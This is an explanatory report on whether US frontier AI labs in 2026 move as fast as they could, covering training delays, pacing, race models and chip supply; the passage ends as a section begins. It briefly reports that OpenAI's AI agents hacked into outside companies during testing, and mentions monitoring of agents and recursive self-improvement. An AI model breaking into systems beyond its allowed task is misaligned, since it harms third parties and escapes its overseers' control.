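# Are US AI labs moving as fast as they could, and if not, why not?

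## What "as fast as they could" means

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The United States has five: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls their contest a race in which the leaders are "rarely more than a few months apart". But *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same essay announced a delay in training Anthropic's next generation of models, from November to January. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped one stage of training on its newest models for two weeks in the summer, after its AI agents hacked into outside companies.

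By late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of these companies had also signed a petition for an international framework to slow all the labs down. They said "intense competitive pressure" kept any one lab from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On September 12, Amodei called for a slower pace, and within nine hours Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). They call this pacing, a deliberate limit on how fast capabilities advance. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that training and technical progress would continue under pacing, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called a stop or pause "infeasible and undesirable".

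A lab can race, hold back in some areas, and want everyone to hold back further in the same year. Whether it is moving as fast as it could depends on which of its activities are measured and what counts as possible.

### From experiment to release

Every step in making a model needs compute, which is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that labs use to train, test and run their systems. The work begins with experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how researchers design an improvement, write tests to see whether it helps, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs and bad behaviour, and merge the ideas that work into a main training run. A failure at any of these steps can delay the rest.

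Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of AI's abilities and risks. It produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who steals the weights has the model, and Amodei gave the need to protect them as one reason for Anthropic's delay.

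In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, such as math problems or coding, and receives a reward for good results. Most capability gains once came from bigger pretraining runs. By early 2026, more of them came from RL and other work after pretraining, and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. A pause in RL therefore slows a lab's progress more than it would have a few years ago.

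Labs alternate training with testing. Some tests measure how useful a model is, and others measure how dangerous it is, such as whether it can break into a well-defended network. Labs use the results to apply their safety frameworks, which are published rules on which safeguards a model needs at given levels of capability. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and on August 7 the company announced preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A lab writes its own framework and can loosen it. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

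The next step is internal deployment, in which the lab uses the model for its own work, often before outsiders can use it. Running a trained model is called inference. Internal and customer use both require it, so a lab's researchers and its paying customers compete for the same chips. Models now write much of the code and help run the experiments that lead to their successors, so this step feeds back into the first. This loop, in which labs use AI models to build more capable ones, is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). In the extreme case, it involves no humans. The last step is release, when customers get access through an app, a programming interface or, for some models, a download of the weights.

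In practice the steps overlap. A lab may be running experiments for one model, training a second and selling a third.

### Three paces

A lab has at least three speeds, though news reports often treat "slowing down" as one thing. The pace of research is how quickly the capability of its best model rises, the pace of internal deployment is how quickly that model enters the lab's own work, and the pace of release is how quickly the public gets it. There were delays at every step in 2026, and they did not all slow the same thing. In a new kind of delay, Anthropic now waits 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described the waiting period as an experiment and a small first step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement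 (RSI).

| Step | A delay in 2026 | What it slows first | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | OpenAI cut frontier models off from research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then restored them case by case | Research | OpenAI |
| Pretraining | Anthropic moved the start of its next run from November to January | Research | Constantin |
| Reinforcement learning | OpenAI stopped RL for two weeks on models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold | Research | OpenAI |
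| Testing | OpenAI kept many Astra workloads, evaluations among them, on hold until it could move them to more secure systems | Research, then release | OpenAI |
| Internal deployment | Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Internal deployment, then research | Lotz |
| Release | Anthropic held back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve | Release | Constantin |

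A lab can release models much more slowly without slowing its research. Suppose a lab finishes a stronger model every four months, in January, May and September, and has always released each one immediately. This year it holds back the May model until December while it builds better filters. Customers go eleven months without a new model, so to them the lab seems to have stalled. Meanwhile, the staff have used the May model since May and finished the September model on time. Research may even have sped up, because the chips that would have served the May model to customers are free for experiments.

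Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the company revealed in April 2026 without releasing, came close to this pattern. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) notes that Anthropic said its staff had used Mythos widely in the later stages of its development, and that a preview version had made them four times as productive on average. Companies have good reason to work this way. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that automating scarce expertise, including AI research, is too valuable an advantage to give up, and that firms will want to use their most capable systems in-house even for purposes they consider too risky to offer outside.

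A lab could also restrict its internal use of a model without delaying the model's release. Anthropic's 14-day rule limits what its researchers may do with a new model, but the rule itself would not stop the company from selling that model on the first day.

Over a longer period, the three speeds affect one another. Sales help pay for chips, so a lab that releases nothing for a year will probably have fewer chips for research, unless investors make up the lost revenue.

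### Three baselines

"Could" also needs a baseline. The narrowest is the same-resources baseline, which is how fast a lab could go with its current staff and compute if it dropped its voluntary restraints. One such restraint is OpenAI's new monitoring of models at work, which the company says uses computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference it monitors, though the share varies considerably by type of work. OpenAI also wrote that its tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

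This report does not count serving customers as a restraint, though it takes a large part of a lab's chips. The compute left for experiments and training is the lab's R&D compute. The economist Li Gan uses a similar definition in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), where full speed is the path a lab follows with its usual division of compute and no regulation. In Gan's numerical scenario, half the compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. A lab could go faster than this by moving all the chips that serve customers to capability research. Under Gan's illustrative square-root rule, in which four times the research compute doubles the speed of research, the move would make the lab about 38 percent faster at first, but would leave it no revenue to pay for the next data centre.

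The buyable-resources baseline adds all the compute and talent that investors would fund. There is more compute to buy, since Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's inputs, has found that much of the world's AI compute is outside the top frontier labs. Money may not be the immediate obstacle either, at least for Anthropic, whose expansion was the test case in Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). The national-effort baseline is the widest and covers how fast the country could go if the government pooled money, power and chips in one project. Epoch AI once estimated that such a project, funded at the Apollo programme's share of the economy, could do a training run about two years ahead of schedule.

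The same lab can score very differently on the three baselines. Suppose a lab uses all its R&D compute and observes no voluntary restraints, which puts it at 100 percent of full speed on the same-resources baseline. Suppose also that investors would pay to double its R&D compute, and that a national project would have ten times the lab's current amount. If Gan's square-root rule held and staff were no obstacle, the lab would be at 71 percent on the buyable-resources baseline and 32 percent on the national-effort one. An otherwise identical lab that gave up a tenth of its speed for safety would be at 90, 64 and 28 percent, so it would trail the first lab by only a few points on the national-effort baseline. The multiples are invented, and nobody knows the true exponent.

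Some statements about the labs' speed seem to conflict only because they use different baselines. On September 9, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted a post in which Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". This suggests that labs were then near a maximum, yet OpenAI had reported significant delays three weeks earlier. Both can be true if "maximum speed" means the industry's ordinary course, as in Gan's definition, and the delays are measured against what OpenAI could have done with its existing chips and staff.

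Amodei uses a different baseline, Anthropic's position relative to its rivals. He called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the gap between rivals is only a few months. The same delay is small compared with the two years that a national project might gain.

### Four explanations, and what would count as evidence

In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (August 2026), the technology writer M.G. Siegler compared the mood among the labs to a caution flag in motor racing. He wrote that the labs might be trying to shut out competitors, rein in their spending before selling shares, or cope with a shortage of compute, or they might be afraid of what they were seeing in their models. Most of these possibilities fit within four broader explanations.

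According to one account, competition already keeps every lab close to full speed, because a lab that slowed would lose customers and staff to the others. Release dates and spending can help test this, especially if a lab shortens a delay to a release when a rival launches something.

A second account is that compute limits the labs, and that they would go faster if they had more chips, electricity and money. Evidence for this would appear in supply contracts and chip allocation. A lab short of compute should have no idle chips and should be rationing its chips between researchers and customers.

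Labs may instead be limited by people and organisation, and unable to turn extra chips into progress quickly enough. Records of staff time would help settle this, especially if they showed how long experiments wait for someone to fix a bug or make a decision.

The remaining explanation is caution about safety, which means that labs could go faster today but choose not to. Incident records can help check this, since a hold made for safety should usually begin after an incident or a worrying test and end once the safeguards are in place. Anthropic's delay doesn't fully fit this pattern, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. The better evidence in that case is that the company is moving more than 100 staff, including several of its most senior leaders in capability research, to alignment, security and safeguards.

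Release dates alone reveal very little about why a model is late. The lab may lack the chips to serve it, have found a bug, or fear misuse. Records of chip use are more informative, though they too can support two explanations at once. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, most of the computing power this freed went to training and experiments on its other models, which suggests both that the restriction was real and that other projects wanted the chips.

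Most of this evidence comes from the labs themselves. OpenAI counted its own chips and its agents' successes, and called the measurements preliminary. Outsiders have few ways to check them. California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a description of how a model has been used. But Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what a lab must disclose about internal deployment.

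The companies also have reasons to slant their accounts of how fast they are moving. Looking careful can help a lab win lighter regulation, while looking fast can help it attract investors. Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks when Amodei announced the delay. In September, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they did not, their appeals were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the firms they are supposed to restrain. As a remedy, Amodei has proposed embedded evaluators, outside examiners with the same access as employees, who could check training itself as well as finished models. By November, Anthropic had begun working with some.

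## The case that competition keeps labs near full speed

If a lab loses money, customers and staff with every week of delay, it already has strong reasons to go as fast as it can. The policy analyst Dean Ball made the financial part of this argument in June 2026, while objecting to government limits on who could use frontier models. Ball wrote that labs recover a large part of a model's cost in the few months after its release, before rivals catch up and profit margins shrink, so "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

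### A few months to earn the money back

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated that OpenAI took in about $6 billion in the four months from August to December 2025, when GPT-5 was its main model. It spent about $4 billion of that on the computing needed to run its models for users, leaving a gross profit of about $2 billion. That covered only about 40 percent of the roughly $5 billion the company had spent on research and development in the four months before the launch, which is itself a narrow measure of the model's cost. They attribute GPT-5's short time as the leading model to competition, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

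GPT-5's gross profit works out at roughly $16 million a day. If rivals' launches would have ended its run on the same date regardless, launching two weeks late would have cost OpenAI up to about $220 million. The direct loss would probably have been much smaller, because the $6 billion includes revenue from OpenAI's older models, and most subscribers would have kept paying while they waited. Some of the research also carries over to later models.

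A lab's lead probably lasts no longer now than it did before. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. But not all customers leave when a better model appears. PitchBook's investment analysis *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months, while the cost of switching suppliers lasts longer, especially for companies with contracts of $1 million a year or more.

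A lab that falls behind its rivals for a few months may grow more slowly, even if it keeps most of its customers. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rose 45 percent over three months to $16.8 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's prospectus, counts this as a slowdown and attributes it mainly to a period when Anthropic's models were less useful than its rivals', though it also mentions a possible seasonal dip.

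Investors also watch who is ahead. Sevilla and colleagues point out that even an unprofitable model can help a lab raise money for the next one by demonstrating progress. When Anthropic filed to go public in June, the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reported analysts' argument that listing first could be decisive, because investors might not want two large AI offerings at once. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. A company that believes this has a reason to hurry its research as well as its releases.

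The evidence on talent is more mixed. OpenAI awarded its staff $6 billion in stock in 2025, or roughly $1.5 million for each of the about 4,000 employees it had at the end of the year. Stock is worth more to a recruit if the company seems likely to win, which favours the leader, but a company that is behind can offer more pay. The blog essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, tried to beat OpenAI by offering individual researchers as much as $1 billion.

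### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the argument as a mathematical game in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so taking precautions slows a team down. The larger µ is, the more capability matters relative to skipping precautions. When µ is close to zero, all the teams are about equally capable and the one that takes the fewest precautions wins.

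Only the winner's safety level, s, affects what happens next. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if another team wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

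The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth se to it, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε, but only if this team wins, so the expected cost is ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

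s = µ / (en),

or total safety if µ is at least as large as en.

Suppose two teams, with µ = 1 and e = 1, both start at a safety level of 0.8. Each has a 50 percent chance of winning and an 80 percent chance of success if it wins, so its expected payoff is 0.40. If one team cuts its safety to 0.7, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 percent and its expected payoff to about 0.42. The other team then has a reason to cut too. The cutting stops when both reach 0.5, where each team's expected payoff is 0.25. A team that cut further to 0.4 would have a 59.5 percent chance of winning, but its expected payoff would fall to about 0.24, so neither team does.

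The result is a 50% chance of disaster. If both teams had kept to total safety, each would have had an expected payoff of 0.50, twice as much as it has here. The example resembles the prisoner's dilemma that Axios saw among the labs in July, in which each side gains by acting alone although all would do better by cooperating.

Lower enmity between teams would make the race safer. For n teams with enmity e, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives each team's expected payoff in this game as S/n + (1 − e)S(n − 1)/n, where S is the expected safety of the winner. The first term comes from winning and the second from a rival's success. If enmity in the two-team example falls from 1 to 0.5, both teams choose total safety, and each team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.75. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could lower enmity by sharing discoveries, merging or agreeing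 on common aims.

The table gives the chance of disaster in several versions of the game, calculated from their formulas with µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams raise the risk in every column. When nobody knows any capability, a team with four rivals will probably lose, so it has little reason to worry about how dangerous its own AI would be if it won. But cutting corners still improves its chance of winning as much as before. When every team knows every team's capability, the danger comes from the top two being close, and they are usually closer when there are more teams. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, because only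 weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

Knowledge of rivals' capabilities raises the risk because the leader learns how much safety it can keep and still win. Suppose everyone knows that team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B 0.5, and enmity is 1. If A chose a safety level of 0.6, B could win by choosing just under 0.3. A is sure of winning only if it lowers its safety to 0.3, the size of its lead, because B could not then beat it even by taking no precautions. The chance of disaster would then be 70 percent, or 90 percent if the lead were 0.1.

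Even in this game, competition doesn't always push teams to full speed. The two ignorant teams in the example still slow down half as much as they would for total safety. Teams drop nearly all precautions only when µ is close to zero or the number of teams is very large.

### How well the model fits the labs of 2026

Some of the assumptions fit well. There are several strong teams, and each can judge fairly well from public benchmarks how capable the others' released models are. Precautions can also slow a lab down, though how much depends on the precaution. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules then under discussion, mainly disclosure and tests for dangerous abilities, would add about 1 percent to the cost of training, and that outside audits and tracking the location of chips might add another 1 percent. OpenAI's monitoring of its own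 agents costs far more than these measures would.

The assumption of a single prize fits AI labs badly, because they sell products throughout the race and several can prosper at once. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) presents a later model in which teams share the income from intermediate products in every round, in proportion to their speed. Such a market still rewards speed, but a team that comes second also earns income during the race. AI systems other than the winner's can also do harm. OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies during a test, before any lab had won the race.

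Gan (2026) changes both assumptions in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In this model, a catastrophe can begin at any lab, and arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize without guaranteeing it. A lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent when all three are level. With three labs, each accepts a further month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard, a running total of the monthly risk, by at least 0.083. Under a single rule that maximised their joint payoff, the labs would accept the month for a reduction of 0.0025. Most of the difference comes from the contest for the prize, and the rest arises because each lab counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds.

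In this model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under the common rule, they would take 69 months. But Gan took the 18 months from a published scenario and adjusted the strength of the contest until racing labs chose to spend half their compute on research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest must be to explain a race at that speed, but it can't establish that real labs are racing that fast. The common rule nearly halts capability research, leaving it only 0.06 percent of compute, but that result depends on assuming a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed and leaving customers' revenue out of the labs' payoff.

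In Gan's main version, as in most versions of the 2013 game, each lab races harder when more labs join. With two labs, each puts 11 percent of its compute into capability research. With three, each puts in 50 percent, and with four, each reaches the upper limit of 95 percent. This result assumes that the industry's total hazard stays fixed as labs join. If each new lab adds its own hazard, labs don't necessarily race harder, though the total risk still rises in Gan's examples.

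The 2013 model also lets each team choose only once, whereas real labs can watch one another and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate as alignment research and institutions improve. Whenever the better of the two firms' AI models is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and self-interest alone can make them slow down. At intermediate levels of risk, they may race or slow down, depending on what each expects the other to do.

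Even when the firms pace, a firm that is behind always races until it catches up. The leader advances to a chosen distance above the threshold and then pauses. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. A firm that can hide a new model for some time before deploying it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to break the truce. The labs of 2026 do keep strong models in-house, which favours racing. In the 2013 model, secrecy had the opposite effect, because knowing more about rivals made teams less careful.

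Some experimental evidence suggests that people who are behind act this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a game of at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

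Players chose the unsafe option about as often with a maximum risk of 90 percent as with 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. Both results went against the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. In exploratory analyses, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind rather than ahead. The effect of position was weaker, and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The players were also individuals risking their own winnings, without a board, regulators or a safety team.

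Labs don't all respond to competition in the same way. In early September, with both companies preparing to sell shares, OpenAI warned customers that Astra's safeguards might mistakenly flag legitimate work and slow or stop it. Anthropic instead advertised that its new models would intervene 85 percent less often on medical and biology questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The figure could reflect looser filters or more accurate ones, but OpenAI was evidently willing to annoy some customers while competing for them.

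### How competition can slow research

Economists have long found that competition encourages innovation in some conditions and discourages it in others. Competition could therefore make the labs work hard and still leave research slower than it could be.

Competition can slow research by leading labs to use chips to win customers. In 2025 OpenAI spent about $4 billion on computing for free users, according to figures compiled by Sevilla and colleagues, who describe the free service as the company's main form of advertising. Researchers could have run experiments on those chips. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* treats this choice between customers and internal work as the central problem for the large cloud companies too. But free users may later pay, so the $4 billion is an upper limit on what research lost, and the net loss could be zero.

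Secrecy can make labs repeat one another's work. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it said little about its methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later, and Meta then reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had done it. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) uses these cases to show how quickly knowledge spreads, but they also show skilled people spending months on problems that someone else had already solved. How much time the industry loses this way is unknown. The loss may be modest, because rivals learned from o1's release that the approach worked, and that was probably the most valuable thing to know.

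Ending the secrecy might not speed up research, either. In Gan's model, labs that publish every finding immediately can't gain a lead by working faster, so they slow to the pace of the common rule. The model leaves out the effort labs would save by not repeating one another's work, and in practice labs would publish with some delay.

Poaching can break up a team mid-project, and the lab then has to replace both the researchers' skills and their knowledge of undocumented work. But the researchers take some of that knowledge with them, and Arbel and Tokson list poaching among the main ways advances spread. A move could therefore slow one lab and speed up another. Meta's billion-dollar offers show how much a researcher can be worth to a rival, but they are little evidence of how long a departure stalls the researcher's old project.

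Competition may also push the leader to keep a strong model to itself. In 2017, Google published the design of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. That gives labs a reason to hide their next breakthrough. If the leader hides a model, rivals don't learn what is possible and outside researchers can't use it in their work, though the leader's own research may go faster, as Anthropic's did with Mythos. Fear of misuse could also explain Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back, since the company described the model's ability to find security flaws at the time.

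### Whether there is a race at all

The law professors Arbel and Tokson dispute that AI development is a race. They focus on the United States and China, but much of their argument also applies to companies. They argue that AI development has no finish line, and that knowledge leaks so quickly that a leader's progress often helps its rivals advance too. AI products also have few network effects (advantages a service gains as more people use it), so an early market lead need not last. Recursive self-improvement could change this by letting a leader's advantage compound, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to limit it.

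They also argue that talk of a race can help create one. When one side speeds up because it fears losing, the other takes this as a threat and speeds up too. Such talk also gives labs that neglect safety "a convenient alibi." Fernández Domingos and Han cite a 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh for a similar concern, that race rhetoric may undermine cooperation on responsible development. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* adds that industry leaders stress the race with China when it helps them avoid regulation, and sell China advanced technology when that is profitable. One of its examples is David Sacks, who opposed safety rules while serving in the White House and also worked to loosen chip export controls.

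The best reply is that companies can race even if nobody ever wins, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, and when the risk of disaster is low, this is enough to keep both at full speed. Leaks of knowledge to rivals can add to the pressure, because a lab whose lead lasts only four months has to earn its money quickly and then produce something better. But leaks also reduce what a lab can gain from being first, so their overall effect on speed is uncertain.

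The claim that talk of a race creates one is harder to answer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when risk is in the middle range, a firm will race if it expects its rival to race, but can hold back if it expects its rival to do the same. The warning in a prospectus that Anthropic will lose unless its AI learns to improve AI is evidence of real competition, but it also gives Anthropic's rivals a reason to expect a race.

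## The case that chips, power and money set the limit

Competition gives labs reasons to hurry, but they need compute to do so. Kim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI sent its investors a memo in April 2026 with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". On this view, labs are short of chips because factories, power stations and lending can't grow as quickly as demand.

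### What labs would do with more chips

Labs spend most of their R&D compute on experiments, and much less on the final training runs that produce their models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that testing whether a new algorithm still works at large scale takes a lot of compute. With twice the chips, a lab could run twice as many tests at once, or larger ones, and learn sooner which ideas to use in its next model.

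The same essay compares the frontier labs with Chinese and open-model developers that have roughly a tenth of their compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Developers with few chips can copy the leaders' ideas and train on the outputs of stronger models, which may make their compute go several times further. Epoch AI doubts this is enough to close a tenfold gap and concludes that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of chips, because the labs with the most compute also pay the highest salaries and probably employ the best researchers.

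In 2026 the labs seemed short of compute. OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator, to free chips for other work. Kim wrote in April that Anthropic's Claude often went down because too many people were using it. By May, renting an AI chip for an hour cost about 30 percent more than it had at the start of the year.

When customers want more than a lab expected, its researchers can lose chips. Dario Amodei explained why in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A lab decides how much compute to buy a year or two ahead, and customer demand then largely determines how much is left for research. In Amodei's simplified example, a lab spends $100 billion a year on compute. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half for research, which leaves a profit of $50 billion. If demand were 40 percent higher, serving it would take $70 billion of compute. Profit would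 rise to $110 billion, but research compute would fall from $50 billion to $30 billion.

Amodei also said that the returns to research compute are roughly logarithmic, so each extra chip helps less than the last, and each doubling adds about the same improvement. Raising research from 50 to 70 percent of a lab's compute multiplies research compute by 1.4, which adds about half as much improvement as a doubling. He suggested that the lab might do better to spend the money on serving customers or hiring better engineers.

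### How much compute each lab has

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of the five labs was using at the end of 2025. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same number of calculations per second. A lab with a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once.

| Lab | Median estimate, December 2025 | 90 percent range |
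|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The estimate for OpenAI is one of the firmer ones, because the company has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses. That capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. OpenAI's computing power grew even more, about 17-fold, because newer chips do more with each watt. The estimate for Anthropic depends mainly on OpenAI's memo, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Cheaper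 chips or a burst of growth late in the year could explain the difference.

In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five labs together were probably using less than half. The newer figures roughly agree. The table's medians for the five labs add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Between 12 and 16 million were then operating worldwide, depending on how long new chips took to install. That puts OpenAI's share at 11 to 15 percent and the five labs' combined share at 38 to 51 percent.

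The rest is already in use. Google and Meta use large numbers of chips to choose what people see in their feeds and ads, and Google rents many others to outside customers. Smaller AI developers and companies running open-weight models probably use much of what remains. A frontier lab can get these chips by outbidding their current users, but the five labs can't all do so on a large scale. If each had doubled its compute at the end of 2025, together they would have needed 12.3 million H100-equivalents, or most of the world's supply.

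OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training. If these proportions still held in December, OpenAI had about 870,000 H100-equivalents for R&D and Anthropic had at least 595,000. Anthropic would have matched OpenAI's R&D compute if it had used 73 percent of its total for R&D. OpenAI's lead in R&D compute may therefore have been much smaller than its lead in total compute.

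### Chips and memory

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures the advanced chips that Nvidia, AMD and most other AI chip companies design. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, as quoted by the semiconductor news site SemiWiki. A factory begun in early 2026 would therefore reach full output between 2029 and 2031. If TSMC also has to develop a new generation of chip technology, the whole process takes more than five years, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

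TSMC is expanding quickly by its own standards. In July it raised its 2026 investment budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, compared with about $41 billion spent in 2025. Zhang (2026) reported in *台积电法说会* that TSMC had nearly 25 construction projects under way by October. They included a newly announced factory for 3-nanometre chips, an advanced type that many AI processors use. The factory will not begin volume production until the first half of 2028. Meanwhile, TSMC is converting older production lines.

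In October, TSMC said that demand still exceeded supply even after it allowed for its customers' finances and the electricity available to them, and that it expected supply to be tighter in 2027. Park (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, also reported that the company had sent teams to the United States to check on power supplies and data-centre construction. Wei was less definite, saying that the gap between supply and demand remained large but that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow (Zheng, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). TSMC sells the chips, so it has an interest in reassuring investors about demand, but its spending suggests it believes what it says.

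TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by only about 5 to 9 percent a year. The supply of AI compute can grow much faster, because newer chips do more work and TSMC can move production from phones to data centres. But high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, already brought in 68 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter. If TSMC moved all its other production to that category, the category's revenue would rise by less than half at current prices.

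After TSMC makes the processors, it has to connect them to memory in a single package. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that CoWoS, TSMC's main process for this, was still in short supply. TSMC may be able to relieve this shortage sooner than it can build more chip factories. Market rumours in July put packaging output at 200,000 wafers a month or more in 2027, and the necessary equipment took at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026).

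Memory is also scarce. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of chips that supply data very quickly. SK hynix, one of the main producers, said in October 2025 that it had sold virtually all the memory it could make through 2026, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). It expected high-bandwidth memory to remain in short supply in 2027. The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* reported that the company had just opened a new factory ahead of schedule, after two years of construction. SK hynix planned to begin full-scale production there in 2026. Producers have favoured AI memory over ordinary memory, which has made ordinary memory scarce too.

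### Data centres, electricity and finance

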